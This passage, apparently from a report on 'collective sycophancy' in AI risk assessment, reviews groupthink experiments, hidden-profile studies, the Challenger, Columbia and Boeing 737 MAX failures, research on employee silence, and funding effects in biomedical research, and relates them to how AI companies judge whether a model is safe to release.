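Experiments can vary the antecedents of groupthink one at a time, and Esser's review covers 11 laboratory studies. In an experiment that M. L. Flowers published in 1977, teams played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were friends and others were strangers, and trained leaders behaved either directively or non-directively. Each member had facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many of these facts each team brought up. Teams with directive leaders brought up fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. It made no difference whether the members were friends. Flowers didn't assess whether the final decisions were worse.

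Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment is the most relevant to collective sycophancy. Her groups had to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Groups whose directive leader announced a preferred solution early proposed and discussed fewer alternatives and tended to accept the leader's choice. Yet their members privately agreed with that choice less than did members of groups whose leaders encouraged participation. Their stated judgement moved closer to the leader's than their private opinion did, even though the leader had no control over anyone's pay.

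Leaders may not need to argue for anything to have this effect. Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith chose leaders by their scores on a test of the need for power, and groups under high scorers mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided sooner. Filling a group with people predisposed to conform did not produce the same result. In one experiment in Esser's review, leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but their groups discussed more alternatives. Still, the finding that leaders can narrow a discussion has held up across different tasks and several ways of choosing or instructing the leader.

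The evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink is much weaker. Flowers found that cohesion had no effect, as did Fodor and Smith. In three experiments, members of cohesive groups held back their doubts less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted, possibly because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although they found tentative evidence of a harmful effect in large groups whose members were held together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task.

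Two experiments in the review dealt with risk. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) strengthened some groups' sense of identity by having members wear group labels and discuss what they had in common. These groups considered their solutions to a workplace problem less risky than other groups considered theirs. The experimenters also told some groups that a video of their performance would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as groupthink theory predicts, but so did less cohesive groups under little threat, which the theory doesn't explain.

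The other experiment, by Marceline Kroon and colleagues (1991), had participants play prison administrators responding to a riot. Those who expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree and were less willing to take risks, especially if they would have to answer individually. Their decisions were also closer to what two experts recommended. Kroon and colleagues thought accountability would help groups trying to avoid a disaster but not groups excited by a possible great success. People at a company about to launch a powerful model could be in either state of mind.

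Turner and Pratkanis concluded that experiments rarely produced the full pattern of groupthink, that few showed worse decisions, and that none had confirmed the whole sequence from antecedents to symptoms to defective decisions. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, although textbooks routinely presented the theory as fact. The Psychologist quotes Janis himself as saying that researchers must find practically all of the symptoms, not just a few, along with the antecedents and the expected defects. Esser, however, thought it was too early to reject the theory, mainly because researchers had no reliable way to measure several of its parts.

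In 2005 Robert Baron, who had run the eyewitness experiment, argued that Janis was largely right about the symptoms of groupthink but wrong about the conditions needed to produce them. In his view, ordinary groups censor themselves, close ranks and overrate their own side even without unusual cohesion, a crisis or a domineering leader. If so, groupthink is more widespread than Janis supposed, and its symptoms are less useful for explaining a particular failure. If, for example, 80 percent of groups that decide badly show self-censorship, and so do 70 percent of groups that decide well, then learning that a group's members censored themselves raises the probability that it decided badly only from 50 to 53 percent, assuming good and bad decisions were equally likely to begin with. Investigators who find these symptoms after an accident, as several did with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger,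 need to know how common the symptoms were before launches that went well.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also miss a danger when nobody is under pressure at all. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best on the full evidence. In one condition, the researchers divided the facts so that each of A's good points was known to only one member of the group, while everybody knew A's bad points. They did the reverse for candidate B:

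| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Each member has reason to prefer B, but the four together have enough information to see that A is better. When every member had all the facts, groups chose the best candidate 83 percent of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the facts were divided among members, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most supporters at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussion suggested that it had left members with the same one-sided views of the candidates.

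Stasser and Titus explain this by two biases in what people bring up. The first is a matter of arithmetic. Say that five testers are reviewing a model, and each of them happens to mention any given fact they know 40 percent of the time. A fact that all five know comes up unless all five leave it out, so its chance of being mentioned is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 percent.

A fact that only one tester knows comes up 40 percent of the time, whether the panel has five people or ten. Doubling the panel to ten raises the chance that a fact every tester knows will come up to more than 99 percent. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer. A tester who has seen one alarming result and a dozen reassuring ones may lean towards release like everyone else, and then argue for it with the reassuring results.

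A worrying result can go undiscussed without anyone suppressing it. Suppose one tester on a five-person panel got past a safeguard in a long session that nobody else saw. The other four know only the standard tests, which the model passed, and they spend the meeting on those. If she thinks her result is an oddity, she may not raise it, and the panel's unanimous "low risk" rating will rest on less evidence than its members have. A written report that everybody reads would help only if it included her result. This differs from deliberate silence because she would readily describe the session if somebody asked what she had found that wasn't in the report.

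Getting people to talk more doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had received, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 25 years of hidden-profile experiments found the same preference for shared information, and found that groups facing a hidden profile were much less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

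Hidden profiles can occur without sycophancy, but a leader can make them worse. In Flowers's experiment, the facts that groups with directive leaders failed to mention were ones that only some members had. If the head of a review opens by saying that the model looks ready, a tester with an odd result has another reason to leave it out. An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether she forgot it, thought it unimportant or kept quiet to avoid annoying anyone.

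### From student groups to expert teams

Most of the subjects in this research were students, and very few were professionals. That seems to matter little for judging lines. Bond and Smith found no difference in conformity between students and other people, although only 15 of their 133 experiments had clearly used anyone else. Two of those experiments varied the status of the planted majority. In one, the majority ranked above, below or level with the subject. In the other, hospital patients and technicians heard wrong answers from people posing as patients, technicians or physicians. Status made a negligible difference in both. But physicians know no more about the length of a line than technicians do, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a superior speaks within their own expertise or will later write the technician's appraisal.

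Expertise should give people some protection against conformity. Many of Asch's independent subjects resisted the majority because they were confident in their own judgement, and a specialist who has run a test dozens of times has grounds for such confidence. This protection is probably weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, where developers have no past disasters to learn from and experts disagree about what the tests mean.

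Lasting relationships might help a group's decisions as well as harm them. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When each person had clues that the others lacked, groups containing people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers just added up their opinions. Together with the results on cohesion, this is evidence against the idea that a close-knit safety team is worse at hearing bad news than a panel of strangers.

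The largest difference between the experiment and an AI company is that employees have careers at stake. The students in Bern spent about 40 minutes with people who had no say over their futures, while a developer who contradicts the head of research may work for that person for years, with shares and a promotion at risk. If leaders without such power could narrow a discussion within one session, leaders who have it can probably do at least as much, but nobody has measured how much more. Employees can also do things the students could not, such as check a result overnight, raise it again the next week, or talk to a colleague in private before the meeting.

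Asch's famous 37 percent conformity rate is a poor guide to how often developers give way, because his subjects each faced a unanimous majority alone, on a question they could answer by looking. In a company with hundreds of researchers, a worried tester can usually find at least one other person who shares the concern. Asch's results suggest that this would remove most of the pressure from peers, provided that the other person is willing to say so in the same room.

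## Accident inquiries and field studies of silence in other organisations

Nobody's job depended on the answer in the laboratory experiments. In January 1986, engineers at a rocket manufacturer tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Their company backed them at first, then reversed its position the same evening after its customer objected. The decision is unusually well documented, and scholars have used it to support very different explanations of how organisations misjudge danger.

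### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joint in the first fraction of a second after ignition. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for the next morning was 26°F (−3°C).

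The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, used testimony to reconstruct the teleconference held the evening before the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it. Thiokol asked to leave the line for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty.

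During the break, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections.

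The Challenger case nearly meets the working test for collective sycophancy. NASA made its wishes plain, and Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation although the flight data had not changed. The commission concluded that management did so "to accommodate a major customer".

But Thiokol's managers also had technical reasons. In tests, O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them, which suggested that the joint could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. A joint had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was uncertain. Lund testified that NASA's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. It was reasonable to doubt himself because others who knew the joint well disagreed, but it would be dangerous to do so because they were the customer. Marshall's managers knew the joint well and were also the customer, so we can't tell from the testimony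 which mattered more. Mason said that their remarks had made little difference to him.

Lund also said that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail. When Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Suppose that everyone on the call honestly thought the risk of disaster was between 1 and 20 percent, and would tolerate at most 5 percent. The launch is off if the engineers must show that the risk is below 5 percent, but it goes ahead if they must show that the risk is above 5 percent. The decision changes without anyone revising or shading an estimate, so looking only at people's estimates would miss this kind of pressure.

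### Groupthink or a risk that had come to look normal

Several researchers have read the launch as a case of groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, coded each relevant statement in the commission's report as evidence for or against an element of the theory. They found 88 such statements, twice as many for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch.

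This is weaker support than it appears. Investigators looking for the causes of a disaster record more of what went wrong than of what went right, so a two-to-one ratio might appear in the report on any accident. The coding also leaves room for judgement. Esser reports that one team found all eight of Janis's symptoms in the Challenger decision and another analysis found five, although both relied mainly on the commission's report. The people on the call also worked for two employers at three sites and argued openly for about two hours, so they were hardly the close-knit group that Janis described.

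The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a deeper problem with the source they all used. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she began by assuming that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, then worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the commission had called as witnesses only the seven who opposed the launch, so the public record made the engineers look more united than they were.

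When Vaughan read NASA's rules, she also found that the apparent rule-breaking had followed them. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each of the next six flights. Vaughan learned that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The waivers had looked to the commission like ignoring a safety rule. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked the commission when it appeared on booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts.

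Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find unexpected damage after a flight and treat it as a warning. After analysing it, they would conclude that the joint had enough margin and classify the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight would return safely, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging later damage. Each step could be small, but small steps can compound. If each review accepts damage 10 percent worse than the last, the level accepted after ten reviews will be about 2.6 times the original.

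The shuttle's safe returns were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. But if each flight had carried an independent 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe returns in a row. Those flights also provided no direct evidence about a launch far colder than any of them.

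Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the drift. The first is what she calls the culture of production. Engineers expected to trade safety against cost and schedule, because their profession had trained them to and because Congress and the White House had underfunded NASA. The second is structural secrecy, in which a problem gets lost between an organisation's layers even though nobody conceals it. Day-long arguments over thick packs of charts shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review.

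This differs from collective sycophancy because nobody needed to hide a doubt to please a superior. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage, and Vaughan found that managers and engineers had agreed on them. Money still affected what people worried about. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic cost.

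Vaughan's account probably explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. By then the engineers saw the danger and said so. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, "but, you know, really I'm not of that grade structure". That sounds like deference to rank. After reading Vaughan's manuscript, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan replies that the same culture governed the teleconference, but it is difficult to test an explanation that covers both the engineers' objection to the launch and the reversal that followed.

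The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint's flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's emphasis on poor communication by managers has dominated discussion of the accident. The two accounts imply different remedies, because replacing bad managers helps if they suppressed warnings but does little if their successors inherit the same budget, forms and definition of acceptable damage.

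### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch in January 2003 and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The original design requirements barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. Yet investigators found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. On average, shuttles returned with 143 dents in their heat-protection tiles. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank that would shed foam on Columbia's flight, and NASA cleared the next mission by restating its earlier reasoning. The manager who chaired Columbia's mission team reread that reasoning while Columbia was in flight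 and called it "lousy" in an email.

The burden of proof had also reversed again. Managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit, so the engineers had to show that the foam strike was dangerous without pictures that might have provided the evidence. They relied partly on a computer model built for debris hundreds of times smaller. Days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it". Vaughan says the manager's predecessor might have said the same about O-ring erosion before Challenger.

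Columbia strengthened the case against blaming individuals, because the pattern had returned even though most of the senior people had changed. Vaughan had warned that this could happen in her 1996 book on Challenger. The Columbia inquiry endorsed her theory in its chapter on how the agency's history had caused the accident, but the endorsement isn't independent because Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The photographs and flight records support the theory better than the inquiry's endorsement does.

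The inquiries leave open how to tell normalisation from learning. Normalisation also preceded every successful flight with a damaged O-ring, so its presence does not mean that an accident is near. Engineers cannot stop for every deviation in an experimental machine, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* points out that the shuttle engineers' repeated fixes seemed to be working. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would have to ask whether anyone understood why the damage occurred, and whether anyone had stated in advance how much damage would ground the fleet.

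### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, Boeing had a commercial rival, and it launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It describes heavy pressure at Boeing to hold down costs and keep to the schedule, including a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. Any feature that regulators considered new and important could lead to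 that training and trigger the payment. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

People inside Boeing raised the right questions. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design and continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but they kept it running. Management clearly overrode a safety concern in his case, but investigators traced the two crashes to MCAS and did not find that factory errors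 had caused them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, was supposed to be an outside check, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Several of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. When Boeing surveyed employees in this role in 2016, 39 percent of those who answered reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

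The survey is valuable because Boeing carried it out before the crashes, when hindsight could not affect the answers. It doesn't show how many of these employees changed a finding because of the pressure, since some may have felt pressured and still refused to sign.

Delegation also made it harder for the regulator to notice what it had missed, a problem the Transportation Department's inspector general examined in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021). Boeing first presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system. In 2016 it gave the software more power over the aircraft at low speed, but key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the revision. Even if they had been entirely independent of Boeing, they could still have approved the aircraft, because they were assessing an outdated version of the system.

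The MAX therefore involved at least two separate failures. The pressure on employees who acted for the regulator fits collective sycophancy fairly well. The other was that information did not reach the people who needed it, and honest reviewers cannot correct for facts they never receive. An innocent mistake also contributed, since many engineers seem to have believed that pilots would recognise the problem from their existing training. The committee's majority staff wrote the House report knowing the outcome and looking for failures, and it gives less space to the many decisions at Boeing that turned out well.

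### What employees keep from their bosses

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to study silence in organisations where nothing has visibly gone wrong, which accident inquiries cannot do. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The concerns were often about the competence of a colleague or manager, or about how the organisation did its work.

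The most common reason for silence, which 30 percent gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Others feared damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. Slightly fewer mentioned retaliation or punishment. If AI developers are similar, protecting them from dismissal might not remove the most common reasons for silence.

The 85 percent figure is the share of people who had kept quiet at least once, not how often they did so. An employee with a 95 percent chance of raising each concern would have an 87 percent chance of keeping quiet at least once over 40 concerns. The study shows that silence is a common experience, but not what share of serious warnings goes unspoken. Its sample of 40 people is also too small to represent employees in general.

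*Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, asked why people stay silent even under bosses who welcome criticism. Detert and Edmondson drew on interviews with 190 employees of a multinational technology company, then used surveys of other working adults to develop and test a questionnaire. They identified five beliefs that people apply without much thought:

- The boss will take criticism of a project or procedure as personal criticism.
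- One shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- One shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- One shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after the researchers controlled for personality and bosses' behaviour. The belief about solid data matters most for new technologies. Boisjoly had a well-founded worry but could not quantify it, and a tester who sees an AI model do something strange once may be in the same position. She might stay silent even if her manager has given no sign of wanting a low estimate.

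The finding therefore complicates the hypothesis of collective sycophancy. If people carry these rules from one job to the next, their silence won't vary with what their current leaders want. It would bias risk assessments in a consistent direction, and comparing reports before and after a change of leadership wouldn't reveal that bias.

Both studies rely on people's own accounts of their silence. Some people may blame fear when they forgot to raise a concern or didn't care enough about it. Others may have decided that their own judgement was wrong, as some of Asch's subjects did, and so would not report having stayed silent.

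### Flattered chief executives

Silence deprives leaders of bad news, and flattery can make them less inclined to look for it. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed executives and directors of large and mid-sized American companies about how often they praised the chief executive's judgement or overstated their agreement with it. The researchers then compared the answers with how highly chief executives rated their own abilities and with what the companies did afterwards.

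Chief executives with high standing among other business leaders received more flattery and more insincere agreement. Those who received more of both overrated their own judgement more and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Poor performance then tended to last longer, and the chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs eventually.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring sycophancy towards the people who make the final decision, and the order of events supports Park, Westphal and Stern's explanation. But flattery was not assigned at random. An arrogant chief executive may both attract flatterers and cling to a failing strategy, in which case arrogance would explain part of the link between the two. The outcomes were also commercial, and these leaders were slow to correct their mistakes even with profit figures every quarter. A chief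 executive who is wrong about a rare catastrophe might get no correction at all before it happens.

### How far AI companies resemble these organisations

Frontier AI companies compete to release products and leave much of the safety assessment to their own employees, which is the arrangement that caused most trouble at Boeing. Outside assessors generally see only what the company lets them see. If a company gives a model new abilities after outsiders have examined it but before release, those outsiders could be in the same position as the FAA's engineers, however frank they are.

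A run of releases without a disaster can also lead to normalisation. Suppose a company releases a model whose safeguards fail in 2 percent of tests, and no disaster follows. A rate of 3 percent in the next model may then look like a small change from an accepted standard. The first release is even weaker evidence of future safety than a safe shuttle flight, because the next model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't.

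In other respects AI companies are in a worse position than aircraft makers. Engineers can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, and they know what it is supposed to do. Testers have no equally settled measure of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a manager can more easily demand proof that nobody can supply. A new airliner also needs a certificate from a government agency before it can carry passengers, whereas under OpenAI's framework the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model.

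Some differences favour the AI companies. Nobody could recall Challenger after ignition, but a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, at least until outsiders have copies. Vaughan argues that engineers' specialised skills tied them to their employers. Experienced AI researchers are in demand elsewhere, which should make it easier for them to object, but also makes it easier for the most worried to leave.

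## Funding and findings in biomedical research

Accident inquiries cover only a handful of disasters, so they can't show how often a customer or employer sways a technical judgement. In medicine, researchers can compare many studies by funder, because companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, governments and universities pay for others, and most published reports name the funder. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used this information to measure the funding effect, the statistical link between who pays for a study and whether the results favour the payer.

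Most research on biomedical funding finds a link between company funding and findings that favour the company. The cause of this link is harder to identify, because a company can end up with favourable findings without any scientist trying to please it.

### Counting favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

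Sponsored studies reported that the product worked more often than independent studies did, with a risk ratio of 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34, or 67 of every 100 sponsored studies if the independent figure is again 50.

Many papers on funding report an odds ratio rather than a risk ratio, which makes the same gap look bigger. Odds compare favourable studies with unfavourable ones, so 50 favourable studies in 100 is odds of 1 and 80 in 100 is odds of 4. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found an odds ratio of 4.05. Much of the difference between that figure and the risk ratio of 1.27 can come from the choice of measure. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded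 Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,532 trials from three leading medical journals. The main result was positive in 82 percent of the industry-funded trials and 54 percent of the others, which is a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3.9.

Lundh and colleagues also pooled six papers that had checked whether each study's conclusions matched its own results. They matched less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a risk ratio of 0.83. At that ratio, if conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Six papers are not many, but this is the part of the review closest to sycophancy, because readers can see the results and only the interpretation departs from them.

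Careless research doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials use a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers such things as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, how many dropped out, and whether the report omits outcomes that the researchers had planned to measure. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these points, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who is receiving which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks don't detect.

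The review's evidence on harms is inconclusive. Four papers gave a risk ratio of 1.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93), so sponsored studies might report reassuring findings about side effects a third less often than independent studies, or almost three times as often. AI risk assessment is about harm, but the firmest numbers on the funding effect are for other outcomes.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

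Sponsored trials could have better results because companies test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors.

For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and alone funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few independent trials, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 12 percent of the time even if funding had no effect. Oostrom therefore assembled 509 published, randomised, blinded trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

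Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine illustrate the method. In those that the drug's manufacturer sponsored, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31 percent on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25 and 23 percent, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo figures matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more whether they took paroxetine or a placebo.

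When a drug's manufacturer was involved, the drug's advantage was on average 49 percent larger across all the comparisons, and the drug was 73 percent more likely to rank first in its trial.

This design gives stronger evidence of causation than the Cochrane comparison. Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and pick weaker rivals, but neither habit can create a gap between trials of the same two drugs. The gap also remained after adjustment for dose, patients' age and how long the drug had been on the market. But sponsors were not randomly assigned, and a company might recruit patients who suit its drug in ways the data don't record. The result comes mainly from antidepressants. In the smaller set of antipsychotic trials, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

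The gap was widest when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with one another. A drug's advantage was 83 percent larger in trials sponsored by its own manufacturer, compared with 39 percent larger when independent trials were included. This is what one would expect if each company's trials favour its own product, since switching from a rival's trial to the manufacturer's reverses the bias rather than just removing it. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found the same pattern among industry-sponsored trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. When the manufacturer of the drug under test had funded the trial, the odds of a statistically significant result for that drug were about 20 times higher and the odds of a favourable conclusion about 35 times higher, though both estimates are very imprecise.

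Most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found seems to come from which trials get published. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Only 23 percent of a set of 163 registered antidepressant trials had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that researchers had run about four trials for every one it included. Filling in the missing trials with copies of the known unpublished ones reduced the sponsorship effect by between 50 and 90 percent, depending on how many were missing. This estimate is rough because nobody knows what the missing trials found. The measured features of trial design explained only about 4 percent of the effect, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could explain almost half.

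### Reviews of passive smoking and diet drinks

A company assessing its model's risk has to weigh many tests and reach an overall verdict on harm. The closest medical parallel is a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, who collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. The people who wrote those reviews also had to judge from a whole body of evidence whether a product harmed people. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that authors with tobacco industry affiliations were 88 times more likely than those without to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

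The 88 is an odds ratio, so it can't be compared directly with Cochrane's 1.27, which is a risk ratio. If 10 percent of reviews by unaffiliated authors had found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91 percent of reviews by affiliated authors did, roughly nine times the share.

These reviews nearly pass the working test for collective sycophancy, because reviewers with different funders judged much the same published studies. The evidence wasn't identical, since the reviews appeared between 1980 and 1995 and the evidence changed over those years. Tobacco companies could also have picked scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous, as the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation did. In that case, the money may not have changed anyone's conclusions.

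In either case, the form of the articles allowed biased conclusions. Very few were systematic reviews, so most authors could choose which studies to consider. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so readers could not take it into account.

Funding can also push conclusions in the opposite direction. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Results favoured the drinks in three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry, but in only one of the 23 without industry funding. All four reviews funded by competitors in the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable conclusions. These numbers are very small, but in both industry-funded groups the findings mostly matched the funders' interests.

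Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as a favourable conclusion, which helps explain why 15 of the 23 reviews without industry funding were also classed as favourable. The choice makes sense when the question is harm, because the maker of a product already on sale can tolerate uncertainty about whether it does damage, whereas a drug company needs proof that its product works before it can sell it.

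For medical reviews in general, the evidence is less clear. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, were uncertain whether authors' financial interests were linked to the results of their reviews, but still advised readers to be sceptical of the conclusions when authors had such interests. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* did find more favourable results in cancer research when the authors or the study had received industry money.

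### How a funder's interests reach the findings

Sismondo argues that "funding is rarely just funding". Companies and their contractors typically design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article, while academics whose names appear on it may contribute little. Roughly 70 to 75 percent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms. If Sismondo is right, much of the funding effect comes from companies acting in their own interests rather than from independent scientists shading results out of gratitude for a grant, and "sycophancy" describes only the outsiders who go along with the companies.

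Funding can first influence findings through the choice of question. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) points out that projects that don't fit a dominant funder's priorities are less likely to begin. The published record can then be skewed even if every study in it is sound. The details of the question also affect the findings. In 1996, a review without industry funding concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the patients in that trial were seriously depressed and that even the herb's keenest advocates didn't recommend it for them, so both findings could be correct.

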